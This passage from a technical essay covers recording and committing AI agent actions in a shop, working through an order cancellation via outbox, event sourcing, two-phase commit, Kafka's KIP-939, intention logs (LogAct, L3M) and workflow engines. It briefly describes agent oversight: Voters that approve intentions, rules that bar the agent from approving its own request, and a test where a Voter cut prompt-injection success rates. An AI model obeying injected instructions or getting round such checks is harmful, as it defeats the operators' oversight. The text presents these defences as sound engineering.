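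The usual solution is to make reads wait until the database catches up. Öberg (2020), in *Concepts for event sourcing on Kubernetes*, describes a system in which each write returns its position in the log, and the application waits for its local database to reach that position before showing results. In the shop, cancel_order would return 57, and the harness would pass that number to get_order. The harness should do this itself because a model could omit the number. If the updater still hadn't processed event 57 after a brief wait, get_order would return "unknown" instead of "paid". Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also allow "unknown" as a result in their checks, alongside true and false.

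Alternatively, cancel_order could hold its reply until the updater has finished. This is simpler for the agent, but it gives up the fast response that Waldron lists as a benefit of the pattern, and the tool can still only return "pending" when the database is down. According to Jones (2025), in *The listen to yourself pattern*, the delay in updating the database is why the pattern is less widespread than the outbox, because many existing systems assume their own database is up to date and are hard to change.

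### A cancellation that never takes effect

Waiting doesn't help if the updater eventually rejects the event. Suppose the warehouse ships order 4417 just before the agent cancels it, so the log has OrderShipped at position 56 and OrderCancelled at 57. The updater marks the order as shipped. When it reaches event 57, its update requires the status "paid" and matches no row, so event 57 becomes a permanent phantom event in the log. The refund program has already read event 57 and refunded the customer, who will also receive the goods.

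Waldron suggests validating the request before publishing the event, while the caller is still connected. This catches most impossible requests but not this one, because the tool would have read "paid" from a table that didn't yet reflect event 56. Even with an up-to-date table, the warehouse could ship the order between the check and the publication. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) describe the same race for agents in general, where what an agent saw when it planned an action may no longer hold when the action commits. Morling's article for Decodable adds that unique constraints become difficult to enforce. If two agents give the same single-use discount code to different customers, the database can't reject the duplicate until both events are in the log.

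The refund program's mistake also shows that subscribers don't wait for one another. This is the main objection in CodeOpinion's *Listen to yourself pattern*, because the order service is just one of the event's consumers and the others may act before it does. Putting the full details in the event, as an outbox payload does, saves the other consumers a lookup, but they can still act on a cancellation that later fails.

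Dapr, a platform for building microservices, publishes first but keeps the message private. As Morling describes it, Dapr writes the message to an internal topic, then saves the message's identifier together with the update to the service's stored state. A separate process looks for that identifier and republishes the message on the public topic only if the identifier is there. If the state update failed, other services never receive the message. This requires two messages for every event, plus a lookup and a deletion, and Morling sees no clear advantage over an ordinary outbox.

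### Commands and events

CodeOpinion argues that an "event" published before the database changes is really a misnamed command. A command, unlike an event, asks for something to happen, and the receiver can refuse. If the tool publishes CancelOrderRequested instead of OrderCancelled, the log entry is true even if the order has already shipped, because the agent did ask for the cancellation.

Renaming the entry achieves little if the warehouse and refund programs still act on it. The shop needs one topic for commands, which only the order service reads, and another for the events that service publishes after deciding. Kleppmann and colleagues describe a similar payment system. A customer's payment request goes into the log of the account that will pay, where it represents only an intention. A single-threaded process called the executor reads the requests one at a time and checks each against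 the balance. If it approves a request, it records the payment in its own database and appends new events for both accounts, all carrying the original request's ID.

In the shop, an executor would replace the updater. It reads CancelOrderRequested, finds that order 4417 has shipped, and publishes CancellationRejected with the request's ID. The refund program responds only to OrderCancelled, so it issues no refund. The harness can wait for either outcome and pass the reason for a rejection to the model.

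However, the executor now has to both change the row and publish the outcome, which is another dual write. Waldron notes the same problem with a service that announces when it has finished processing. The simplest solution is for the executor to save the outcome in an outbox, in the same transaction that updates the row and the executor's position.

Without an outbox, the executor must be able to publish again after a crash, so it can no longer save its position in the same transaction as the row. If it did, and then crashed before publishing OrderCancelled, it would restart at the next command and never publish the event. It should therefore advance its position only after the broker has acknowledged the outcome. After a crash it will then read the same command again, but the row is already marked "cancelled", so a fresh check would reject the request it had just granted. To avoid this,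 the executor saves its decision with the request's ID when it changes the row, and publishes the saved decision. Subscribers may receive that outcome twice, as they may with an outbox.

The command topic is useful to someone investigating an agent because it also shows the requests that the shop refused, but it shouldn't serve as a record of changes. O'Reilly's *Event Sourcing, CQRS, and Other Stateful Patterns* describes command sourcing, in which a program stores the commands it receives, as a variant of event sourcing. Rebuilding the current state from commands means making every decision again, so a cancellation that the shop accepted last year could fail under this year's rules. Replaying events only repeats the results.

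Some agent software already separates commands from events. In *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), coding agents can't change project files directly. They send structured proposals to an orchestrator, an ordinary program that validates them, writes the files and keeps an event log. Dos Santos Filho states that the system records each event before any irreversible effect. But the implementation he lists writes the files first and appends the events afterwards, so a crash between those steps would leave a changed file with no event. The system's verification could miss the gap, because it rebuilds the project's task list from the log and checks that list, not the files.

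### When the log is the database

Event sourcing removes the second write because the order service keeps no authoritative row for order 4417, only the sequence of events about it, known as a stream. Kurrent, which makes an event-sourcing database, says "the stream is the outbox" because it provides atomic and immediately consistent writes like a table and lets other programs subscribe to it like a message queue.

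To cancel the order, the tool reads the stream and finds two events, OrderPlaced and OrderPaid. The order is paid and hasn't shipped, so the tool submits OrderCancelled on condition that the stream still contains exactly two events. If the warehouse has added OrderShipped in the meantime, the database rejects the append. The tool then reads the stream again and reports to the model that the order has shipped. No phantom event enters the log, and if the append succeeds, an agent that reads the stream straight afterwards sees its own cancellation.

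Plain Kafka has lacked this conditional append. Apache Kafka's *KAFKA 2260* proposed letting a program attach an expected offset to a message, so that the broker would refuse the message if the log had grown past that offset. Apache still listed the proposal as open and under discussion in mid-2024. Offsets count every message in a partition, so an event about any other order in that partition would also cause a refusal. A contributor to the discussion *Allow specifying expected offset on produce* therefore suggested checking each key separately. The contributor's example was a request to rename a support ticket, which becomes invalid once someone has closed the ticket. The broker would have to keep a table in memory of the latest offset for every key.

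A check on the number of events can also reject appends that would have been safe. If an employee adds a delivery note to order 4417, the stream grows to three events and the cancellation fails, though the order could still be cancelled. Zheng and colleagues distinguish such version checks from predicate checks, which test only the facts that matter for the action. The condition `status = 'paid'` in the shop's SQL is a predicate check. After a version check rejects an append, the tool has to reread the stream and decide whether the new event matters. Ordinary code can do this without the model.

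Some reads can still be stale with event sourcing. Each stream covers one order, so listing a customer's open orders requires a table built from many streams, and that table lags behind them. Öberg's system works this way, with three application servers that each maintain their own copy of the data. An agent can safely use such a table to find order 4417, as long as the tool checks the order's own stream before cancelling it. The shop would also have to convert every program that now writes to the orders table, which is a much larger job than adding an outbox.

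Several agent frameworks use event sourcing for the agent's own state. *The Log is the Agent* describes a runtime that computes the agent's working data entirely from its log, so nothing can appear in that data without a corresponding event. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a framework for coding agents that appends the agent's interactions to a log but stores some fields, such as the agent's current status, directly. Neither design covers the shop's orders. When an agent built on one of these frameworks cancels order 4417, its log and the shop's database are still separate systems.

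## Committing to the database and the log together

With an outbox, a service writes to the database and derives the log from it. With listen-to-yourself, it writes to the log first and updates the database from that. Two-phase commit (2PC) keeps both direct writes but makes them succeed or fail together. A coordinator tells the participants to commit only after every one of them has promised that it can, and otherwise tells them to abort. The cancel_order tool could then change the row for order 4417 and publish OrderCancelled itself, and a crash would not leave one without the other.

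### Prepare, decide, deliver

A participant is a system whose state can't be rebuilt from another participant's. Apache explains in KIP-939 that a database with many tables and indexes counts as one participant because it recovers all of them from one log. That is why an order row and its outbox row can share an ordinary transaction. The shop's database and its Kafka broker recover separately, so a transaction that covers both needs a coordinator, which may be a separate program or one of the participants. The cancellation then goes as follows:

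1. The tool changes the order's row and writes the event, each inside an open transaction. Other programs can't see either change yet.
2. The coordinator asks the database and the broker to prepare. Before answering yes, each saves to disk whatever it needs to carry out either decision later, even after a crash. If one answers no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator aborts.
3. If both answer yes, the coordinator writes "commit" to its own log. This settles the outcome, although neither participant knows it yet.
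4. The coordinator sends the decision to both, and repeats it until both have received it.

Between answering yes and receiving the decision, a participant is in doubt. It can't commit, because the other participant may have answered no, and it can't abort, because the coordinator may already have recorded a commit. Until the decision arrives, it keeps its locks and reveals neither the old state nor the new one. The broker can therefore receive the decision a few seconds after the database does without publishing anything wrong in between.

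If the database stops before answering, the coordinator times out and aborts. If the database stops after answering yes, it finds the prepared transaction when it restarts and gets the decision from the coordinator. If the coordinator restarts, it checks its log and resends the commit if it finds one. If it finds no decision, it can safely abort.

### Helland's objection

While order 4417 is in doubt, an employee who tries to reinstate it has to wait. If the coordinator's server takes an hour to repair, the order stays locked for that hour, even though the database and the broker are working.

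The tool also needs both systems running to commit anything. If each is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, the tool is unavailable about 0.2% of the time, or 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. With an outbox, the agent can keep cancelling orders while Kafka is down.

Pat Helland made the best-known case against distributed transactions in 2007, in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions*. He had spent much of his career promoting them, but had concluded that developers of large systems don't use them. Projects that tried, he wrote, failed because the transactions were too slow and fragile. He proposed keeping each transaction within one "entity", a set of data with its own key that always sits on a single machine, and connecting entities by messages. While a program waits for another entity's reply, it records the uncertainty as ordinary business data, such as a tentative reservation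 that it later confirms or cancels.

Helland was writing about systems that had to keep growing across more machines. A team with one database and one broker doesn't have that problem, so his point about fragility applies to it more than his point about performance.

Distributed databases still use 2PC internally. *A Tree-Structured Two-Phase Commit Framework for OceanBase* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the cornerstone of consistent transactions, but with high overhead. In the usual design, a transaction that touches 100 partitions of the data has 100 participants to prepare and commit, even if all the partitions are on one machine. OceanBase, a distributed database from Ant Group, treats partitions that share a log as a single participant, which removes 99% of the coordination in that example. Xu and colleagues also added explicit "unknown" states, so that a participant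 that has lost its record of a transaction can't cause a mistaken abort by giving a wrong answer when the coordinator queries it again.

OceanBase's engineers could make these changes because they control every participant. The shop's database and broker come from different developers, and both have to support the protocol. NServiceBus moved to an outbox partly because RabbitMQ didn't support the protocol.

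### Two promises that Kafka breaks

Kafka already runs 2PC internally. A Kafka transaction can write events to several partitions, each of which is a participant. Subscribers that use the "read_committed" setting receive the events only after the transaction commits. But Kafka's own coordinator decides whether to commit, and Kafka doesn't keep a transaction in doubt while an outside coordinator decides.

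One problem is that restarting a producer, the client that writes events to Kafka, aborts any transaction it left open. The abort happens when the producer registers again, as it must after a restart, under its transactional ID, a name that stays the same across restarts. The other problem is that Kafka aborts any transaction still open after a time limit, 15 minutes by default.

Either one can lose an event. Suppose the tool sends OrderCancelled inside a Kafka transaction and commits the database, but crashes before it commits the Kafka transaction. When the tool restarts, Kafka aborts that transaction, so the order is cancelled but its event is missing.

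KIP-939 would remove both problems. Artem Livshits of Confluent opened discussion of it in August 2023, partly to help Flink, a stream-processing system that already coordinates Kafka transactions from outside. Flink works around the restart problem by accessing private parts of Kafka's client code. Its users can only raise the time limit and hope that no transaction exceeds it.

The proposal argues more broadly that dual writes lack only atomicity when something fails, whereas the drawbacks of database-first and log-first designs are fundamental. But it doesn't consider an outbox, which avoids both the odd formats and the stale reads. With 2PC, the shop could still avoid the outbox's relay and its extra copy of every event in the database.

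### Eight steps, and two for recovery

Just as the updater in the listen-to-yourself pattern saves its log position together with the order's row, the tool in KIP-939's recipe saves the identity of its Kafka transaction there. The identity consists of a producer ID and a counter called the epoch. Suppose the tool's previous transaction was 42:6, meaning producer 42 and epoch 6, and the next is 42:7. To cancel order 4417, the tool does the following:

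1. Begin a database transaction.
2. Begin a Kafka transaction.
3. Send OrderCancelled to Kafka.
4. Prepare the Kafka transaction. Kafka's client waits until every event is safely stored, then returns the identity 42:7.
5. Change the order's row to "cancelled".
6. Replace 42:6 with 42:7 in a small table that has one row per transactional ID.
7. Commit the database transaction.
8. Commit the Kafka transaction.

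After a restart, or if the database commit in step seven fails or returns no answer, the tool recovers in two steps:

1. Read the saved identity from the database.
2. Pass it to Kafka's client, which compares it with the prepared transaction. If they match, the client commits the Kafka transaction, and otherwise it aborts.

The commit in step seven decides the outcome for both systems. The same database transaction writes the row and the identity, so the database has 42:7 if and only if the order is cancelled. In effect, the database's log serves as the coordinator's log. The database never has to prepare a transaction and never holds one in doubt, so the recipe works with any store that supports strictly consistent atomic writes, including a simple key-value store such as RocksDB.

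If the process dies just before step seven, the database discards both updates, which leaves the order as "paid" and the saved identity as 42:6. Kafka still holds OrderCancelled in transaction 42:7, hidden from read_committed subscribers. The restarted tool reads 42:6, which doesn't match 42:7, and aborts the Kafka transaction. The warehouse never receives the event, and the harness can run the tool again.

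If the process dies just after step seven instead, the order is cancelled and the database has 42:7. The restarted tool finds a match and commits the Kafka transaction, and the warehouse receives the cancellation. Until then the event is hidden, so if the restart takes long enough, the warehouse could still pack and ship the order. An outbox has a similar delay, but its relay can deliver the event even if the tool never runs again.

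### An old process that wakes up

A process that has been replaced may only have frozen, not crashed, and may resume after its replacement has taken over. KIP-939 handles this on Kafka's side by giving the replacement a higher epoch, so that Kafka refuses requests from the old process. Kafka still remembers 42:7 for the comparison. KIP-939 rejects the alternative of keeping the same epoch because two running processes could then mix their events in one transaction.

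The new epoch doesn't stop the old process at the database. If it froze after step four, the replacement reads 42:6 and aborts the event. The old process then wakes up, carries out steps five to seven and cancels the order, whose event is now gone. An extra column in the identity table, here called owner, prevents this:

```sql
BEGIN;
-- Steps 2 to 4: send OrderCancelled and prepare transaction 42:7.

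UPDATE orders
   SET status = 'cancelled'
 WHERE id = 4417 AND status = 'paid';

UPDATE kafka_transaction_state
   SET prepared_transaction_state = '42:7'
 WHERE transactional_id = 'cancel-tool-1'
   AND owner = 3;
-- Roll back, and abort the Kafka transaction,
-- unless each update changed exactly one row.

COMMIT;
```

The replacement starts its recovery by raising the owner number and reading the saved identity in one statement:

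```sql
UPDATE kafka_transaction_state
   SET owner = owner + 1
 WHERE transactional_id = 'cancel-tool-1'
RETURNING prepared_transaction_state;
```

If the old process has already updated that row but not committed, this statement waits for it to finish and then returns the correct identity. If the old process reaches the row later, it no longer finds owner 3 and has to roll back.

### Events out of sequence

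The recipe finishes its Kafka work before touching the order, so the tool locks the row only from step five to step seven. This largely answers the objection about locks but creates a new problem. Suppose the agent and an employee change the delivery address of order 4417 at the same moment. The agent's event enters the log first, but the employee's program reaches the row first, so the database ends up with the agent's address while the warehouse ships to the employee's.

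The tool can prevent this by locking the row before it sends the event. But it then holds the lock while it waits for Kafka, so a slow broker blocks everyone else who wants to change the order.

Concurrency causes another difficulty. In the first week of the discussion, Roger Hoover asked whether all the threads of a web server could share one transactional ID, and suspected that they couldn't unless the database handled their requests one at a time. Kafka allows each producer only one open transaction, so if 50 agents cancel orders at once, the shop needs 50 producers, each with a transactional ID that stays the same across restarts. If a new deployment runs only 20 producers, the transactions of the other 30 may be left unfinished.

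### Transactions that never expire

Subscribers that use read_committed can't read past an open transaction, even if later transactions in the same partition have committed. If the tool dies after sending OrderCancelled, the warehouse stops receiving events about every order in that partition. Today Kafka ends the wait by aborting the transaction when it reaches a time limit. KIP-939 removes the limit for these transactions, because Kafka could otherwise abort a transaction when the database may commit the same change. Arjun, another participant in the 2023 discussion, asked what would happen if a producer died and never came back. The proposal relies on monitoring and manual repair in that case.

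This applies even if the tool dies before step four. The designers decided against having Kafka record which transactions are prepared, since that would add another write and the outside program has to track this anyway. Kafka therefore can't safely expire the unprepared ones either.

The proposal limits the danger by turning the feature off by default and requiring a special permission to use it. It also adds a metric for the age of the oldest open transaction and a command that lets an administrator forcibly abort one. But an administrator who uses that command after step seven deletes the event for an order that is already cancelled. Running the two recovery steps under the dead tool's transactional ID is safer because they produce the correct result in either case.

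Shops could also avoid the stall by leaving read_committed off, which is Kafka's default. Their subscribers would then receive events from transactions that later abort, and the warehouse would act on cancellations that were never committed. The recipe only works if every program that reads the log uses read_committed.

### What Apache has released

KIP-939's page gives its status as "Accepted", which means that Kafka's developers have approved the design, not that the feature is available to use. Kafka's 2025 release plan for version 4.1.0 lists the proposal among those postponed to a later release. Kafka's *Upgrading* page doesn't list it among the notable changes in any version from 4.1.0 to 4.3.1.

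In the meantime, the contributor rreddy-22 submitted code for the new way of restarting a producer and revised it after review. In a May 2026 email quoted by PoAn, Omnia Ibrahim, the 4.4.0 release manager, said developers had marked KIP-939 for that version but still had issues to resolve. Apache Kafka's plan for 4.4.0 lists more than two dozen proposals, but KIP-939 isn't among them.

Apache Kafka's *Downloads* page lists version 4.4.0, released on October 22, 2026, as the latest. Maison (2026), in *Kafka Monthly Digest*, counts 26 implemented proposals in that release and lists 4.5.0 as in progress. KIP-939 is very unlikely to be one of the 26, so a team that needs a solution in late 2026 shouldn't rely on KIP-939.

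KIP-1310, a 2026 follow-up proposal from Apache Kafka contributors that is still under discussion, would move KIP-939's new methods from the producer to a small separate client, the TransactionSession. It argues that a program that only needs to finish a transaction would otherwise have to start a full producer, with its memory buffers and sending threads. A TransactionSession could resume a transaction that another process had started, so a shop could use one to clean up transactions left open by tools that never restart. KIP-1310 describes KIP-939's methods as if Kafka already had them, but it is a design document and doesn't show that Apache has released them.

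Oracle's *Class KafkaProducer&lt;K,V&gt;* documents another option, a version of Kafka's producer that stores events in an Oracle database and gives the program a connection to that database. Aborting the transaction undoes both the row changes and the events. Because the database is the only participant, there is no in-doubt state and no need for 2PC. Without a separate broker, however, a database outage also stops the subscribers.

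### Systems that cannot prepare

Even when finished, KIP-939 would cover only the first half of cancel_order, because the card processor and the mail server cannot join the transaction.

A mail server has no prepare step. It accepts or refuses a message, and the shop can't recall a message once the server has accepted it. To take part in the commit, the server would have to store the message, guarantee that it could still send it after any crash, and wait however long the shop's coordinator took to decide. Most web APIs also carry out the action in a single request and report the result in the reply. Their operators have little reason to add a prepare step, because a customer's crashed program could then tie up their resources indefinitely.

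Card payments come closer than most, because a shop can reserve an amount on a card and later either collect or release it, which resembles preparing and then committing or aborting. But the reservation expires after some days whatever the shop has decided, and a prepared participant must not abort on its own. Kafka's time limit has the same fault. Reservations also work only for taking money, and the agent is trying to give money back.

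The tool can still include a RefundRequested event in its Kafka transaction, as it can with an outbox. But the later call to the card processor is outside the transaction, so if the connection drops, 2PC provides no way to tell whether the customer got the money.

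## Recording an agent's intention before it acts

The card processor and the mail server can't join a transaction, but the harness still decides what to write down before it contacts them. It can store an intention record, a log entry that states what the agent is about to do, and run the tool only once that entry is safely on disk. In a simple harness this takes two extra lines, one on each side of the tool call:

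```python
call = reply.tool_call             # cancel_order, order 4417, call-5
log.append("intention", call)      # returns once the entry is durable
result = run_tool(call)            # never runs if the append fails
log.append("result", call.id, result)
```

If the process dies during the third line, the log already shows that the agent was about to cancel order 4417. An outbox needs an insert in every tool, but these lines are in the harness and cover every tool it runs.

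### What a database log has that an agent's log lacks

Databases have followed this rule for decades, using the write-ahead log. In *LogAct*, a paper from Meta, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) start from it and ask why it doesn't transfer directly to agents. A database describes each change in a fixed format and owns the affected data, so after a crash it can use the log to finish or reverse incomplete changes. An agent's action may be Python code that the model has just written, with no defined way to undo it. Logging "refund 60 to this card" in advance doesn't give the shop a way to take the 60 back, and running the entry again could pay the customer twice.

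The other standard techniques don't work here either. Some services stay available by running the same commands on several machines, each with its own copy of the data. Three copies of the shop's agent would send three refunds, because they would all use the same card processor. Restoring a snapshot fails because the shop can't return the customer's inbox to an earlier state. LogAct keeps the rule of logging before acting but gives up automatic undo.

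### LogAct's four stages

LogAct gives each agent its own append-only log, the AgentBus. Every entry has a type, and separate components run the agent by reading some types and appending others. They work in a cycle:

1. **Inferring.** The Driver sends the latest input to the model. It appends the model's reply and, as a separate entry, the intention it extracts from that reply.
2. **Voting.** One or more Voters read the intention, check whether it is acceptable and append their votes.
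3. **Deciding.** The Decider applies the current voting policy and appends a commit or an abort.
4. **Executing.** The Executor reads the commit, runs the action and appends the result, which the Driver passes to the model. After an abort, the cycle skips this stage.

A commit here is permission to run the action, not a database commit. A LogAct Voter judges whether the agent should be allowed to make the change, whereas a 2PC participant, by voting yes, promises that it can carry out the change.

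For order 4417, the main entries would be:

| Position | Type | Appended by | Read by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mail | the shop's chat program | Driver | the customer's request to cancel order 4417 |
| 1 | inference output | Driver | Driver, optionally Voters | the model's reply |
| 2 | intention | Driver | Voters | run cancel_order on 4417, as call-5 |
| 3 | vote | Voter | Decider, optionally other Voters | approve |
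| 4 | commit | Decider | Executor | run the intention at position 2 |
| 5 | result | Executor | Driver | order cancelled, refund pending |

The AgentBus checks permissions by entry type. The Executor runs code that a model has written, so it may append results but not votes or commits, and the agent can't approve its own request. Only administrators may append policy entries, which change the rules for the Voters and the Decider.

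One LogAct policy commits every intention without waiting for votes, so a shop can use LogAct only to keep records. In a test with an older model, a rule-based Voter cut the success rate of prompt-injection attacks from 48.2% to 1.4%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second Voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised task completion back to 78.4%.

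An intention in the log may never be carried out, even without an abort. Suppose the Driver's machine loses its connection and a replacement takes over. The replacement first appends an entry that makes it the only valid Driver. If that entry is at position 9 and the old Driver's intention is at position 10, every component has to ignore the intention. Anyone who reads the log later has to apply the same rule, or they will count an action that no component was allowed to carry out.

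Most existing harnesses are ordinary loops, so adopting the full design means rewriting them. For Claude Code, which is closed source, Balakrishnan and colleagues used hooks that run before each action, write to the AgentBus and wait for a vote. They call this a bare minimum, but it is enough to record each intention before the action runs.

### When the log and the environment are consistent

LogAct defines when the log is consistent with the environment. Let I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ be the committed intentions in log order, E₀ the starting environment, and Eₖ the environment after the Executor has supposedly carried out the first k intentions. The log and the environment are consistent if, for every k up to n, Eₖ is the result of faithfully executing I₁ to Iₖ on E₀.

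Suppose order 4417 is paid and the customer's store credit is 100. I₁ cancels the order and I₂ grants a credit of 30. The order should be cancelled in both E₁ and E₂, and the balance should be 100 in E₁ and 130 in E₂. If an Executor granted the credit before cancelling the order, comparing only the final states would miss the error. The definition catches it because E₁ would have a paid order and a balance of 130.

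This version assumes that only the agent changes the environment, which is never true in a shop. If the customer spends 20 just before the agent grants the credit of 30, the balance goes from 100 to 80 and then to 110, while replaying the log gives 130. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a looser definition, which requires the outcome of each intention to reflect it faithfully, given the actual state just before execution. Raising 80 to 110 is a faithful execution of "add 30", so the log and the environment are consistent under this definition.

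Under the looser definition, nobody can rebuild the shop's balances from the agent's log, because the customers' purchases aren't in it. The shop still needs an event log of all its changes, whoever made them.

Outside changes also limit what a Voter can check, because the warehouse could ship order 4417 between the vote and the action. The paper's advice is to base votes on the logic of the action instead. A Voter can check that the update includes the condition `status = 'paid'`, which the database will test when it applies the update.

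The log makes it possible to define and check consistency, but consistency still depends on an Executor that does what the intention states and reports the result truthfully.

### Storage, time and availability

To measure the overhead, Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent write, compile and run a small C program. The task took 30 seconds and added about 80 KB to the log. The harness's system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, made up 70 KB of that. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step but logs only the new parts.

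If the shop's agent handled 1,000 requests a day at 80 KB each, the log would grow by about 29 GB a year. Storing the system prompt once and referring to it afterwards would cut that to under 4 GB. An agent that reads long documents would log far more, so the C program is a favourable case.

The model's computation took most of the time in the test, even when the log was in a geographically distributed store. Waiting for an entry to become durable matters much less for an agent than for a database that handles thousands of transactions a second.

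Availability is a bigger concern. The agent must store an intention before it acts, so an outage of the log stops the agent completely. Keeping the log in the shop's own database avoids adding another system that can fail, since cancel_order already needs that database to run.

Where the log is stored also determines which failures it survives. LogAct can keep its log in memory, in SQLite (a database stored in a local file) or in a remote store. Entries in memory are lost when the process ends. Entries in SQLite survive a reboot but not the permanent loss of the machine. Losing the entries does not reverse a refund that the card processor has already paid.

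### L3M's single writer

*L3M*, from Amazon, applies the same rule with a different structure. Several components append to LogAct's log, which is why it needs typed permissions and a way to shut out an old Driver. In L3M, only one process, the sequencer, writes to an agent's log. Messages, timers, model replies and finished tools reach it through a queue, and it handles them in repeated passes:

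1. It takes the waiting items from the queue and appends those that are consistent with the log.
2. It works out from the log alone what the agent owes next, such as a model call, a tool call or a letter to another agent.
3. It stores records of what is owed.
4. It starts those activities.

When the model's reply requests cancel_order, the sequencer stores the reply and the tool call before it starts the tool. The tool runs outside the sequencer and returns its result through the queue. If the customer writes "actually, keep the order" during a slow refund, the sequencer can log the message immediately, while LogAct's Driver sets it aside until the tool has finished. Neither design stops a refund that is already under way.

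L3M's designers wrote it in Lean, a language whose compiler can check proofs about programs. They cite a property called start_once, which says that the sequencer starts each owed activity once. The property covers only starts, so it doesn't establish how many times the card processor paid.

The rule also covers calls to the model. A customer's message leaves the shop's systems when the harness sends it to an outside model provider, and *L3M* stores a record of that call first. An outbox that records only changes to orders would miss the call.

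L3M also gives agents a limited form of undo. Before a tool overwrites a file, the harness saves the old contents so that it can restore them later. It can't do this for anything that has left the machine, so it rates each tool by the least reversible thing the tool can do. By that measure, cancel_order is irreversible because of the refund and the email, even though the change to the order's row is easy to reverse. By default, a second model reviews an irreversible call before it runs, unless the tool's permissions already limit its reach, for example to a list of named web hosts.

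### Durable workflow engines

Other software was storing agents' steps before either of these papers, mainly so that an interrupted agent could resume. Durable workflow engines such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS run a program as a series of steps and store each step's result. After a crash, they run the program again from the beginning but return the stored results instead of repeating the finished steps. This works only if the code between the steps is deterministic, meaning that the same results always lead to the same next step.

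Balakrishnan and colleagues object that these engines need a developer to define the sequence of steps in advance, and a compensating action for each. An agent's model chooses each step as it goes, and its actions have no predefined undo.

Temporal (2025) had already answered the part about sequence in a blog post prompted by customers who believed the same thing. The deterministic program can be a short loop that asks the model for an action, runs the tool the model names, adds the result to the conversation and repeats. The engine records the model's choice as the result of a step. If the agent crashes after booking flights to Canada, the restarted loop reads the recorded choice and looks for hotels in Canada, whereas a new call to the model might have picked Japan. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* makes the same argument, and Microsoft documents model-directed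 loops as one of two supported ways to build agents on its engine.

So LogAct's objection is wrong about the sequence of steps but stronger on undo. Temporal's *Durable AI* recommends that agent developers use the saga pattern, in which each step has a compensation that reverses its effects if a later step fails. A developer can write a compensation that sets the order's row back to "paid", but nobody can write one in advance for code that a model hasn't produced yet. LogAct has no ready-made undo for such code either, and leaves a model to work out the repair after a crash.

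Engines that store results for recovery differ in whether they first record the intention to act. Temporal's *Events and Event History* describes an entry called ActivityTaskScheduled, which contains the step's name and arguments. Temporal writes this entry before it queues the step for a worker, so the entry serves as an intention record. It remains the only entry about the step until the step ends, even during retries, so someone reading the history before then can't tell whether a refund is waiting, under way or on its third attempt.

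DBOS writes to its database once per step, to store the outcome, so a running step has no entry of its own. An agent built on DBOS still records its intention if the model call is a separate step, because the model's reply, which includes the tool name cancel_order and the order number 4417, is stored before the tool runs. If a developer puts the model call and the tool in the same step, the database has no record of the request until the tool has finished. The separate write adds little load, since DBOS's rule of thumb is that each virtual processor of a PostgreSQL server handles about 1,000 steps a second.

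In the examples in Restate's *Durable Agents*, Restate journals the model's reply, then runs each tool as a separate step and journals its result. The page states that side effects run exactly once, but this is true only of steps that have finished. According to Pydantic's documentation, Restate retries a step that was in progress when the process crashed, so one refund request in the journal may have produced two refunds.

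### Saving before or after the tool runs

Many agents run on a framework without a workflow engine. For these agents, whether an intention record exists depends on the framework's own storage. Three widely used frameworks save at different times.

According to *Runtime Event Loop*, an agent in Google's Agent Development Kit pauses when the model requests a tool and resumes only after the framework has recorded the request in the session's history. The tool then runs, and its result is added to the history. This is the right order, but it helps only if the history is durable, and one of the available session stores keeps everything in memory.

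LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, leaves the choice to the developer. LangChain's *Durable execution* lists three settings:

- "sync" saves the state before the next step starts.
- "async" saves it while the next step runs.
- "exit" saves it only when the whole run ends or pauses for a person.

If the model call and the tool are separate steps, "sync" guarantees that the request for cancel_order is stored before the tool starts. Under "async", the tool runs while the request is being saved, so a crash could leave a cancelled order and no stored request. LangChain describes the risk of a lost save as small, which may be acceptable when the purpose is to resume work. But "async" is a poor default for an audit record, and a developer's post on Juejin, a Chinese programming site, says it is the default.

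OpenAI's Agents SDK stores new input and output after each run completes, according to OpenAI's *Sessions*, which covers the TypeScript version. OpenAI's Python documentation includes tool calls among the items stored at that point. A run can contain many tool calls. If the process dies after the refund but before the final answer, the session has no record of the refund, the request for it or the customer's message. Saving at the end is good enough for the purpose of these sessions, which is to give the model a memory of earlier conversations. A shop that wants intention records can run the same SDK on Temporal, which records each model call as a step, according to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*.

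Settings and defaults change between versions, so a team should test its own installation. It can make a tool sleep for a minute, kill the process while it sleeps, and check whether the request is in the store.

### An intention beside an event

A system that records intentions still needs the outbox. In the shop, the harness stores the intention for call-5 before it runs cancel_order. The tool's outbox row also contains call-5, so an investigator can match the two entries.

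The warehouse program should subscribe only to the events. An intention, like the CancelOrderRequested command in a log-first design, is a request that a Voter may still refuse.

For tools that run through the harness, the intention log guarantees that every action has an entry before it starts. A change made by another route, such as a scheduled script that the agent left on a server, may have no entry. An entry also doesn't prove that the action happened. If call-5 has an intention but no result, the process may have died before the tool started, the update may have matched no row, or the refund may have gone through but its result was lost.

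The entry can also be too vague. The model called cancel_order on order 4417, and the tool's code turned the call into a refund of 60 and an email, neither of which appears in the intention. The shop can fix this by recording a separate intention for each external effect, with the amount and the recipient, just before it happens. The RefundRequested and EmailRequested rows in the outbox already record these intentions. A tool that only calls an outside service, such as one that books a courier, has no database transaction in which to save such a row. For that tool, the harness's entry may be the only record made before the request leaves the shop.

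## Holding outgoing actions until the task commits

An intention record puts every action in the log, including those that turn out to be mistakes. Suppose a customer wants to exchange the shoes in order 4417 for a larger size. The agent cancels the order, the refund and the confirmation email go out, and then the agent finds that the larger size has sold out. The customer would rather have kept the original pair. The log is complete, with an intention and a result for every step, but the shop can't take back the email or the refund.

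Several research groups therefore argue that external effects should wait until the system has checked the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes that a task's effects become visible only after all its required operations and checks have succeeded. Long before AI agents, Gray deferred real actions, meaning those that nobody can undo, until the transaction committed.

Research on crash recovery has a weaker version of the rule. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, point out that a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. So before a system sends any output, it must make sure that it could restore the state that produced that output after a crash. An intention record serves much the same purpose. Holding actions until the task commits adds the condition that the output is still wanted.

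### An outbox that can cancel its entries

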